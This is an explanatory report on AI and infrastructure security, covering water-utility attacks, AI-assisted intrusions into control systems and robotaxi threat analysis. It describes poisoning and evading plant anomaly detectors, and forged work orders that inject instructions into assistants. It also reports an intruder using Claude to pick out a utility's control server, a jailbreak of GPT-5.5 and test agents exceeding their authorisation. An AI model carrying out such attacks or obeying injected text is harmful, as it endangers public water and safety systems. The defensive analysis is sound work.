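A float switch, which tips when water lifts it, doesn't depend on any of these readings. Mounted at 2.8 m and wired directly into the pump's power supply, it stops the pump after 800 seconds, while there is still room for another 2 m³. Large plants apply the same principle in their safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors and controllers.

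The switch does not keep the tank from running dry, though. If the attacker makes the level appear too high, the PLC stops the pump, and the town's demand empties the tank in another 17 minutes. Preventing that would take a second switch near the bottom that starts the pump or sounds an alarm.

Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* cites a US Treasury account of a similar attack that took place in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024. The attackers guessed the password to a vendor-run control screen, and a storage tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes.

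### Deceived operators and disabled alarms

The best-known case of deceived operators is Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed, and replayed recordings of normal readings so that the operators saw nothing wrong. In 2017, attackers targeted the safety equipment at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton or Trisis, reached the controllers of the safety instrumented system but triggered a shutdown, which led to its discovery. If the attackers had gone unnoticed, they could have switched off the plant's last automatic protection and then caused a dangerous fault.

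Both operations took rare skill. The attacks on American utilities in 2026 were much simpler but had some of the same effects. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning from seven US agencies, describes attackers who reached PLCs directly over the internet. They falsified what operators saw on their screens and altered the controllers' programs. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone. At one site, the altered program kept ordinary functions working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

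In the tank example, that would mean deleting both the high-level alarm and the rule that stops the pump at 2.7 m. A float switch would then have to cut the pump's power directly, because the PLC would no longer act on the switch's signal.

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Braham's plant went offline and the city asked residents to use less water. Plymouth lost mobile communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*, most of the affected utilities kept running by switching to manual control, and nine systems in Michigan also reported attacks. New Hampshire Bulletin reports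 that the July attacks hit at least 12 states and that the US government tentatively attributed them to Iran.

A month later, foreign hackers broke into two private water companies in Colorado that each serve fewer than 200 people. They changed pumping cycles and disabled alarms, according to Denver7's *Foreign hackers breached two Colorado water utilities last month*. The governor's office said that, to its knowledge, water quality did not decline.

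These cases are evidence that attackers can falsify displays and silence alarms, and that they are willing to do so at very small utilities. The agencies describe no AI system in any of the affected plants, so the cases don't show that anyone has attacked a water works through its AI.

### The routes that AI adds

#### Training data

An anomaly detector learns a plant's normal operation from past readings. Because plants change, developers retrain it on recent data. An attacker who can alter readings might introduce small false values and increase them gradually, until the retrained detector accepts a dangerous pattern as normal. Moshe Kravchik, Battista Biggio and Asaf Shabtai showed in 2021 that this kind of attack, called poisoning, can work against neural-network detectors, using data that included recordings from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore.

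A detector can also get worse without an attacker. CISA calls this model drift and says that changes to a process can cause it, for instance when a plant runs under conditions missing from the training data. Drift is a routine problem with deployed models, whereas the only publicly reported cases of deliberately poisoning a plant's detector come from laboratories. The two can look alike from the control room, so an operator who retrains the model to correct apparent drift may be training it on more of the attacker's data.

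#### Deceiving the detector

In 2020 Alessandro Erba and colleagues used data from water distribution systems to study how an attacker could hide from detectors of this kind. Replaying old readings, the method used in Stuxnet, worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. With fewer, the replayed values did not fit the genuine ones, and the detector raised more alarms than before. In this respect a learned detector works like the comparison of flows and level, but across many more instruments.

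The researchers then calculated false values that fitted the relationships the detector had learned, and could hide attacks by changing only some of the readings. An attacker at a real plant would need time inside the network to collect data, and would have to keep the false values consistent as the process changed. In real attacks, intruders have falsified operators' screens, but public accounts don't describe anyone defeating an AI detector.

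Attackers might not need to evade a detector if operators already ignore its alarms. Suppose a detector checks the plant every minute and gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, or about 526 a year. If the plant suffers one real attack a year, roughly one alarm in 500 is genuine, and operators will have learned to dismiss the alarms long before the attack comes. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and add to their workload, and advises comparing the false alarm rate with how often real faults occur.

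#### Text that an assistant reads

A language-model assistant on the office network may read maintenance logs, work orders and emails. Contractors and suppliers write many of these, and some utilities also accept messages from customers. Instructions hidden in any of these texts could redirect the assistant, as instructions in the titles of calendar invitations redirected Gemini.

A forged work order could also contain a false claim instead of an instruction, like the false label on CHAI's landing roof. For example, it might list the high-level alarm on tank 2 as faulty and due for replacement. The assistant might then repeat this to an operator who is deciding whether to trust the alarm.

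Researchers have demonstrated these injections on many other assistants. CISA lists prompt injection among the risks for plants but cites no incident in one. The physical danger increases sharply if the utility gives the assistant a tool that changes set points, because a forged work order could then affect the pumps directly.

#### New connections to vendors and clouds

Outward connections are the attack route with the most evidence, although that evidence comes from equipment without AI. Attackers entered through a vendor's control screen in Muleshoe and through internet-facing PLCs in 2026. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'* reports that the security firm Securin found 791 controllers of one type still reachable online on 17 November 2026. Forescout, another security company, found in separate research that seven in ten exposed units used mobile networks.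 Contractors often install the modems, sometimes without documenting them, so a utility may not know the connection exists.

CISA points out that some plant devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A cloud-based service also gathers the plant's readings, and perhaps its engineering documents, in one place outside the plant. An intruder there could learn how the process behaves before tampering with it, and would need that knowledge to fake convincing readings.

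#### Trust and lost skills

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may overlook problems it fails to detect and lose the ability to run the plant by hand. Research on pilots gives some idea of which skills fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls mostly well after years of relying on autopilots, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument.

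If the same holds for water works, operators would still know how to open a valve but might be slow to realise that a level reading is false. Nobody has shown this for AI in a water works. In the July attacks, Minnesota's operators kept the water flowing mainly because they could still work without the automated controls. A plant that uses AI to cut another shift loses some of the people who could do that.

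### What the nine agencies advise

The guidance of December 2025 has four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Staff should know how the system can fail and keep their manual skills. CISA suggests training them to check its output against other sources, such as a separate voltage reading or their own senses.
- **Consider whether the plant needs it.** Owners should first ask whether an established tool would do the job, then settle who may use their data and what the vendor must disclose.
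- **Set up governance and assurance.** Owners should assign responsibilities, audit the system, and test it away from the live process before connecting it.
- **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Owners should log what goes into and out of the AI, define safe limits, and plan how to bypass or replace it.

The guidance is firmest on reliability. AI can produce plausible but false information, and AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. An assistant could still draft a maintenance report, but not decide whether a full tank is dangerous. By the same logic, it should not be allowed to switch off an alarm.

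Under the guidance, when the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through the plant's usual process for approving changes. When it controls equipment directly, CISA advises limiting that control unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors can trigger an alert to that person.

An operator needs the alternative sensors to judge whether a command is safe. In the tank example, an operator who must approve every pump command will still let the tank overflow if the only evidence is the frozen reading. An operator who can also see the flow meters has a reason to refuse. The guidance mentions independent readings several times but never makes them a condition of human oversight, so a utility could add an approval button and believe it had followed the advice.

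CISA wants AI-enabled processes to have a failsafe that returns them to conventional automation or manual operation when set thresholds are crossed. This protects against an AI that breaks down or performs badly. It gives less protection against falsified sensor readings, because the conventional PLC uses the same sensor. The float switch protects the tank whether the AI fails or the readings are false.

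The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant. They also tell owners to ask whether a vendor's product can work on site without constant internet access, whether the owner can turn off its AI features, and where the vendor hosts the model. They say a vendor should inform its customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice.

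One worked example in the guidance shows how a plan can overlook attackers. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company sets requirements for protecting data and keeping false alarms rare, but the only risk it records is replacing equipment too early. Someone who tampered with the readings could cause the opposite error and keep a failing generator in service.

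### Zones, conduits and zero trust

Engineers can use IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, to turn such advice into a layout. They divide the plant into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and define every permitted communication path between zones as a conduit. They then set a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

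A small water works might have one zone for its PLCs and SCADA, one for plant records and forecasting AI, one for the office, and one for each vendor. The float switch would be outside every zone, with no conduit to it. The conduit from the controls to the records could run through a data diode, a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. A compromised forecasting model could then not send commands back to the controls.

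A one-way link also prevents an AI from adjusting set points directly, so an operator has to read its suggestion and enter the new value by hand. For a forecast that changes once a day, this takes a few minutes. For chemical dosing that responds to the river's condition every few minutes, manual entry may remove the benefit of using AI, so the utility has to decide whether a return path with strict limits is worth the risk. For example, a PLC could accept only doses within a fixed range and reject sudden jumps, however the request arrived.

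CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government bodies, takes a related approach. Under "zero trust", a system checks the identity and permissions of every user and device, even those inside the network, and its designers assume that an intruder is already present. On an office network, that can mean frequent logins, encryption and rapid software updates.

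CISA says that applying all of this to plants wholesale would be "neither reasonable nor feasible". Much of the equipment is decades old and cannot check a login. An ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline, and operators cannot restart a running process every time a supplier issues a patch. The guide therefore puts many of the checks around old equipment instead of inside it. Remote staff, for instance, would have to enter through one tightly secured computer that requires a second proof of identity.

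The guide also makes exceptions for safety. Operators need emergency accounts for when the normal login fails, because a lockout during a burst main could do more damage than an intruder. The guide generally ranks digital signatures above encryption for messages between devices, because equipment can still read an unencrypted message if a certificate expires, which keeps the plant running.

Signatures don't help if an attacker has altered the PLC's program, because the PLC will sign the false level. Protecting the program therefore comes first. The FBI and its partners advise owners of one affected brand to turn a physical switch on the controller to its "run" position, and CISA suggests requiring a second proof of identity before anyone can change the logic of critical equipment.

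CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems, which addresses the danger Triton exposed. It also says that a company that detects an intruder on its safety network may be better off shutting the process down and accepting the financial loss. A water utility has a harder choice, since a long shutdown could leave homes, hospitals and fire hydrants without pressure. The guide also recommends that each zone be able to maintain its essential functions without outside networks.

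In July 2026, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain and Canada published further advice on how to isolate vital systems in an emergency. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that CISA urged operators to plan and practise running essential services by hand or through alternative SCADA links. A utility that isolates its systems will lose any AI that depends on a vendor's cloud, so exercises should include working without it.

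The two approaches are compatible, so a utility that has already drawn its zones does not have to start again. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* notes that the International Society of Automation, which develops the 62443 standards, published a paper in 2024 on using them to reach zero-trust goals.

### Europe's postponed duties

All the guidance above is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties. It classes AI as high-risk if a developer intends it as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must manage the systems' risks, build in logging, design for human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Operators also have duties under the Act.

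These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. According to CISA's guidance, existing AI standards are mostly aimed at office systems, which gives that argument some support. The drawback is that utilities have 16 more months to install AI before the duties begin.

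The definition also leaves gaps. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An AI that checks pressure readings for burst pipes would probably count, while one that checks them only for signs of intruders might not. An assistant that summarises work orders would also normally fall outside the category, even though a forged entry could lead an operator to ignore an alarm.

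### Whether small utilities can follow the advice

Demain objects that practice lags far behind the AI guidance. He thinks companies cannot yet secure AI properly in their offices, "let alone" in their plants. TechRepublic's *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* also warns that a shortage of security knowledge in industrial plants could undermine the guidance. It passes on a recommendation to start with small pilot projects.

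The gap is widest at small water companies. The guidance calls for commitment from senior leadership, AI specialists, security teams, audits and regular review meetings. A Colorado supplier with fewer than 200 customers is unlikely to have AI specialists or a security team. Hammer cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which found in 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic federal security requirements. Some had never changed default passwords, and some had left former employees' accounts open.

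The guidance is voluntary, but an expert quoted by ClearanceJobs expects utilities to write it into contracts, and insurers and company boards to judge operators by it. This could indirectly help small utilities that can't inspect a vendor's model themselves. If larger customers insist on an off switch and on-site operation, the vendor may build both into the product it sells to everyone. The same pressure could also produce paperwork that doesn't improve security, which is the complaint of Srinivas Mukkamala, Securin's chief executive. He says utilities spend money on the flaws they hear about while attackers get in through unchanged passwords and equipment that nobody knew was online. His company sells security services, as do several of the companies that contributed to the AI guidance, but the 2026 attacks support him on this point.

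A utility with two operators and no security staff should set its priorities by how attackers have got in before. It should first find every modem and remote login, take the controllers off the open internet, and change the passwords. Next, it should fit protection that works without the network, such as a float switch, and practise a day of manual operation. After that, a forecasting model that receives copies of the plant's data and can send nothing back adds little danger. The utility should not let an AI change pump or chemical settings until it has someone who can recognise false readings.

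## AI-assisted intrusions into industrial control systems

Attackers got into American water utilities in 2026 mostly through controllers exposed to the internet, which takes little skill. Causing serious damage on purpose is harder, because the attacker has to recognise which computer in an unfamiliar network gives access to the pumps and then understand the equipment it connects to. Few hackers know much about industrial plants, but language models can now supply some of that knowledge. AI can therefore increase the threat to a plant even if the plant has not installed any.

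### How a model singled out a water utility's control system

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security, which recovered many of the intruder's files, asked the industrial security company Dragos to help examine an attack on a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of the files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

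The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. In January 2026, after getting into the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office to the plant's equipment and identified the server as a valuable target. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) notes that the intruder had not explicitly asked Claude to look for industrial systems.

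Claude then tried a long list of likely passwords on the server's login page, and none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control system.

According to Dragos, the AI used only publicly known techniques but cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours. The time saving is an expert's estimate, since nobody repeated the intrusion without AI. The evidence is better that the model supplied knowledge the intruder lacked, because the intruder showed no meaningful understanding of industrial systems.

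Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attacks on industry have been limited because too few attackers know how to cause such damage. It calls the password attack worthless but treats Claude's choice of target as valuable. Still, recognising the right server takes only a small part of the knowledge an attacker needs. To make a tank overflow while its reading looks normal, they would also have to work out which readings to falsify and which safety devices would still stop the pump.

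### From the office network to the machinery

On 6 October 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of a test of how far AI models could get beyond the login page. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices on a network divided into office, intermediate and production zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two leading models, which it did not name. Staff gave the models general directions and the boundaries of the network's sections, but no technical documents.

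The models achieved all eight of the firm's goals. In one run, they went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found a robot arm and moved it within minutes. A person had to approve each use of a software flaw and each action with a physical effect.

The approvals weaken the result more if the firm's staff turned down steps that would have damaged equipment or set off alarms, because an attacker might lack the expertise to do that. If the staff simply approved every step, an attacker could do the same in seconds, without any special skill.

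Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a model that tried to change what the operators saw, but first edited a version of the screen that the control room was not using. When nothing happened, it found the live version and took over the whole display. The model also found a gateway with trusted connections to 14 plant devices, including every PLC it had identified. From there, an attacker could send commands to the machinery and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model had inferred this possibility and that the test did not show a real operator being deceived by false measurements.

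The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step industrial attack. In April 2026, AISI said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, but cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had trouble with the office-network steps that came before the control system.

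AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The simulated networks were also small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

The two tests suggest that reaching plant equipment can be harder for a model than controlling it. Once Booz Allen's models reached the devices, they mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. Many industrial devices do not check who sent a command, so a model that can reach them may not need a new exploit to move a machine.

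Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises industrial security services and a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, where the firm ran the test. Eurasia Review notes that the company chose the test's goals and environment, and that independent researchers would have to repeat the test to show how broadly the results apply. The firm calls its findings preliminary and says the effects on a real plant would depend on the plant's design and mechanical safeguards.

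### Making a plan and carrying it out

Frenos, another security company, tested ten unnamed models mainly on planning. The models received information about a target, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had to work out the steps to a given goal. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs.

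Three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the strongest American one 5.2%. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) also reports success rates of only 17.9% to 31.9% for three models that the researchers considered frontier models. The article does not explain why these rates are so far below the roughly 90% achieved by the commercial models. They may come from different models or from a stricter test of complete plans.

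Frenos acknowledges that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. It also says the research did not show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. But its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that better supporting software could have improved the results.

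Even a sound plan can fail when an attacker carries it out. Suppose an attack has seven steps, each with an 80% chance of working. If the attacker gets one try at each, the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

If the attacker gets two independent tries at each step, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96% per step and 0.96⁷ ≈ 75% for the whole attack. This is why the models' ability to recover from mistakes in the Booz Allen test matters. But each failed try gives the defenders another opportunity to notice the attack.

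#### An exploit moved from one controller to another

Some attacks need an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in a device's software. Forescout, the security company that studied exposed controllers, tested whether Claude could adapt an existing exploit from one programmable logic controller (PLC) model to a similar one. The researchers supplied the working exploit, the second PLC and its software.

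Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help. A researcher had to steer it away from false leads and point it to the relevant part of the software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model use. That cost excludes the researcher's time and the earlier stages.

Once the exploit worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two versions that made the PLC send messages over the network. The researchers then asked it to build a tool for controlling the PLC remotely, and one of its attempts permanently damaged the device. Forescout concedes that, without AI, the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster, more cheaply and without breaking the PLC.

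The result shows how one model performed on one task at one point in time. Forescout used Claude Opus 4.6 for the successful stage and names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of frontier models. Forescout expects attacks on industrial systems to require less expert help over time, as has happened with attacks on ordinary software. In May 2026, Google reported what it believed was the first real attack to use an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

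Dragos, Frenos and Forescout also sell security products or services and benefit when customers are worried, so their more cautious findings are particularly useful. Forescout reported that its experiment was slow and destroyed the device, and Dragos says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt industrial plants autonomously.

### Whether AI has caused physical disruption

Help Net Security reported in October 2026 that over the previous six months attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. They also shut down a British gas-turbine power plant for four days. The July attacks reached more than seven states, but not every attack disrupts a utility.

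ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that several water companies could no longer see their connected equipment after intruders changed its settings, and that some equipment shut down. Yeni Şafak mentions an attack in France in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires.

Press reports give conflicting impressions of AI's part in such attacks. On 20 August, TechRadar reported in *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* that hackers were using AI-generated malware to hit US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale". Help Net Security reported in October that nobody had publicly attributed any of the disruptions in the American states or at the British plant to AI.

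The August report was based on *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning from five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA). It describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against poorly protected PLCs. The attackers read data from the controllers and write data to them, possibly to test their methods. The agencies believe the attackers aim to learn about the plants and prepare for later disruption. The warning lists accidents, equipment damage and interrupted services as possible consequences, not as events that have happened.

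Attackers have used AI to write tools and probe American controllers, but no one has publicly linked a physical disruption to that activity. The two reports are compatible on this point, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, interprets the warning the same way. TechRadar makes a stronger claim about the scale than the agencies, which give no number of affected plants.

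AI may have helped with some of the other attacks, even though nothing public links them to it. A victim can usually see what a malicious program did, but may have no way to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Dragos could describe Claude's role in Mexico in such detail because Gambit had recovered the intruder's own files, and investigators seldom have that kind of evidence.

### What cheaper attacks change

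For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making if

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what success would bring, and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose an attack takes ten days of a specialist's time at $1,000 a day and has a 2% chance of success. It is worthwhile only if the attacker expects more than $500,000 from a success. If AI reduces the work to one day plus $500 in model fees, the cost falls to $1,500 and the threshold to $75,000. The figures are invented, but they show how a small utility that was never worth a criminal's time could become a target. Engineers would also have to raise the attack's feasibility rating.

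Governments that want to cause disruption may care more about their supply of specialists than about money. If each attack takes a specialist one day instead of ten, the same team can attempt ten times as many.

AI makes less difference where attacks are already easy. Attackers were willing to break into Colorado water companies with fewer than 200 customers, and they hardly need a frontier model to get into a controller that accepts a default password. AI makes more difference at plants whose owners rely on unusual equipment or complicated networks to deter attackers. Forescout warns that the difficulty of exploiting a flaw is becoming a weaker reason to leave it unrepaired.

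Model developers can make attacks harder by training models to refuse to help, but this protection is unreliable. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in their test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. A developer can suspend the account of someone who misuses a model on its servers, but it cannot cut off attackers who run a model on their own computers.

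The gap between commercial and open-weight models in Frenos' test therefore gives defenders some time, though possibly not much. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two models it tested next exceeded that trend. Supporting software also affects what models can do. In September, Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion without help. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that a model ranked 15th matched Mythos once the firm added an "attack harness", software that helps a model carry out an attack. The test did not involve industrial equipment, but attackers often have to cross an office network to reach a plant.

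### Defending a plant against a faster attacker

Familiar defences still worked in some of these cases. The password on the Mexican server held. In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls, separated networks and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one test a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start. But the models often found another method or route.

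Slowing an attack helps only if someone intervenes before it ends. Suppose an alarm sounds as soon as an intruder breaches the outer boundary, and the technician on call needs 45 minutes to respond. The barriers would have to slow a 16-minute attack by another 29 minutes for the technician to arrive in time, or longer if the alarm sounds late. Booz Allen found that the models became less visible when they used the equipment's own protocols and trusted connections, so it recommends monitoring changes to the controllers.

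Forescout suggests deciding in advance which responses a plant's security software may carry out without human approval, within what limits, and how staff can reverse them. Cutting the link between the office and control networks is a good candidate if the plant can run without it, but shutting down the water supply is a poor one. An attacker can exploit even a reversible response by deliberately setting off the alarm so that the plant cuts its own link.

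Booz Allen also recommends keeping tested backups of the controllers' programs and settings, and practising how to restore them. Restoring the machines may not be enough for a factory. Eurasia Review points out that customers may not trust parts made while an intruder could have changed temperatures or inspection records, even if the parts are sound. Separate measurements that the intruder could not alter would help the factory show which batches are good.

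Some newer defences are designed to mislead the attacking model. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes a product that plants false clues to draw AI agents away from important systems. Booz Allen says its methods reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests, a figure it published in a report released alongside the product. Attackers who know about the decoys could train or instruct their models to look for them.

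Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which took much less time than usual. But a plant can't stop for every patch, so an attacker who finds the same weakness may be able to use it before it is repaired.

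### When the agent is the threat

In 2026, AI agents under test went beyond what their developers had authorised and acted on real computer systems. An agent connected to an industrial plant could therefore be a threat even if no outsider has tampered with it.

Forescout thinks the more immediate danger is a more ordinary failure, in which an authorised agent takes the wrong action on a physical system. In Forescout's experiment, Claude ruined the PLC, a single device on a laboratory bench, while working on the task the researchers had given it. The same mistake by a maintenance agent at a water works could disable a working pump.

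Human approval of an AI agent's commands helps only if the approver can recognise a harmful one. An agent that only diagnoses faults does not need to send commands to the equipment, and one that has to test a repair can use a spare controller that is not connected to the process. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announces Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating AI agents in power systems and other industrial settings. Owners could use such tests to see how an agent behaves when a command fails or a reading is false, before letting it control anything.

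## A threat model for a robotaxi, step by step

A robotaxi company can't defend equally well against every attack, so it has to decide which ones to deal with first. ISO/SAE 21434, the international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, sets out a procedure for this called threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what they need to protect and describe how someone could harm it. They then rate how bad the harm would be and how hard the attack is, and combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

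### UN Regulation 155

In the European Union and some other markets, a carmaker can't sell a new model without such an assessment. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the approval authority to refuse a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not carried out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the vehicle's critical parts and any outside systems it interacts with. The manufacturer also needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages cybersecurity throughout the vehicles' lives, and must report to the authority on new attacks at least once a year.

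An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including staff who misuse their access to the company's servers, an attack that stops those servers, false messages to the vehicle and interference with sensors. It has no specific entry for a misleading printed sign, but manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk".

The authority tests a sample of the manufacturer's protections, focusing on the risks that the assessment rates as high. A threat that the manufacturer underrates may therefore also get less independent testing.

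Carmakers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the requirements of Regulation 155, but the regulation doesn't make the standard compulsory. It mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a car-security company, says the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. Japan applies it too. The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 UN agreement behind the regulation, so the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan did not need approval under it. China now has a mandatory standard of its own.

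The rules also don't fit robotaxi operators well. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, but a robotaxi company may buy approved cars and add its own sensors and driving computer. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists a French proposal from February 2026 to amend the regulation for vehicles converted after approval.

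### The system, its boundaries and its assets

A fictional company runs 500 driverless cars in one city. Each car has cameras, radar and a lidar. A driving computer combines their signals and controls the brakes and steering. The same computer runs a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. A fleet server assigns trips, sends the cars road closure notices and software updates, and connects them to remote staff.

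Engineers draw these parts, add the data that flows between them, and mark the trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Street to sensors | Light, laser and radar echoes, words on signs | Whether the sensors, the map and earlier scans agree |
| Fleet server to car | Trips, closures, updates | Whether the signature is valid and the message current |
| Remote staff to fleet server | Answers to cars' questions, suggested routes | Who is logged in and what they may send |
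| Driving computer to brakes and steering | Movement commands | Whether the movement is within fixed limits |
| Workshop to car | Diagnostic commands, replacement parts | Whether the tool and the part are genuine |

An asset is anything of value in the system. For each one, engineers name the property that an attacker could destroy, because "the server is vulnerable" is too vague to rate. For this company, those properties include the accuracy of what a car detects in its path, the authenticity of the directions and fleet commands it follows, the availability of remote assistance, and the confidentiality of passengers' trips.

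### From damage to attack paths

A damage scenario describes harm to road users without saying how anyone causes it. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, a study of how the standard treats attacks on car electronics, stress that the impact rating should come from this harm and never from how sophisticated the technique looks. Three damage scenarios for the robotaxi are:

- A car drives into people working in a closed street.
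- A car brakes hard on a clear road, and the vehicle behind hits it.
- Many cars carry out a false command at once, which causes collisions and blocks streets.

A threat scenario describes how an attacker causes the damage. Here, an attacker could use a printed sign to send a car into the closed street, use a laser to make a car detect an obstacle that isn't there, or break into the fleet server and take it over.

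An attack path is the series of steps an attacker could take to carry out a threat. To misuse the fleet server, an intruder might steal a staff login, reach the server from the office network, learn how it issues commands, and send one that the cars accept. Another path might start from a flaw in the company's public website. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example method uses the easiest path's rating.

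Published methods differ in how they rate a path with several steps. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates the whole path by its hardest step. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) adds the steps' points together. A path with two steps worth 11 points each scores 11 by the first method, which counts as easy, and 22 by the second, which counts as hard.

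### Rating the three threats

Engineers rate safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately as negligible, moderate, major or severe. For safety, light injuries count as moderate and fatal ones as severe.

The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed, based on "attack potential", gives points for five obstacles. More points mean a harder attack, the reverse of the scoring that Nassi and colleagues used for the calendar invitations. Breier and Hou and Unger and colleagues reproduce the same values:

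| Obstacle | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access (the "window of opportunity") | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made for the purpose 7, several such devices 9 |

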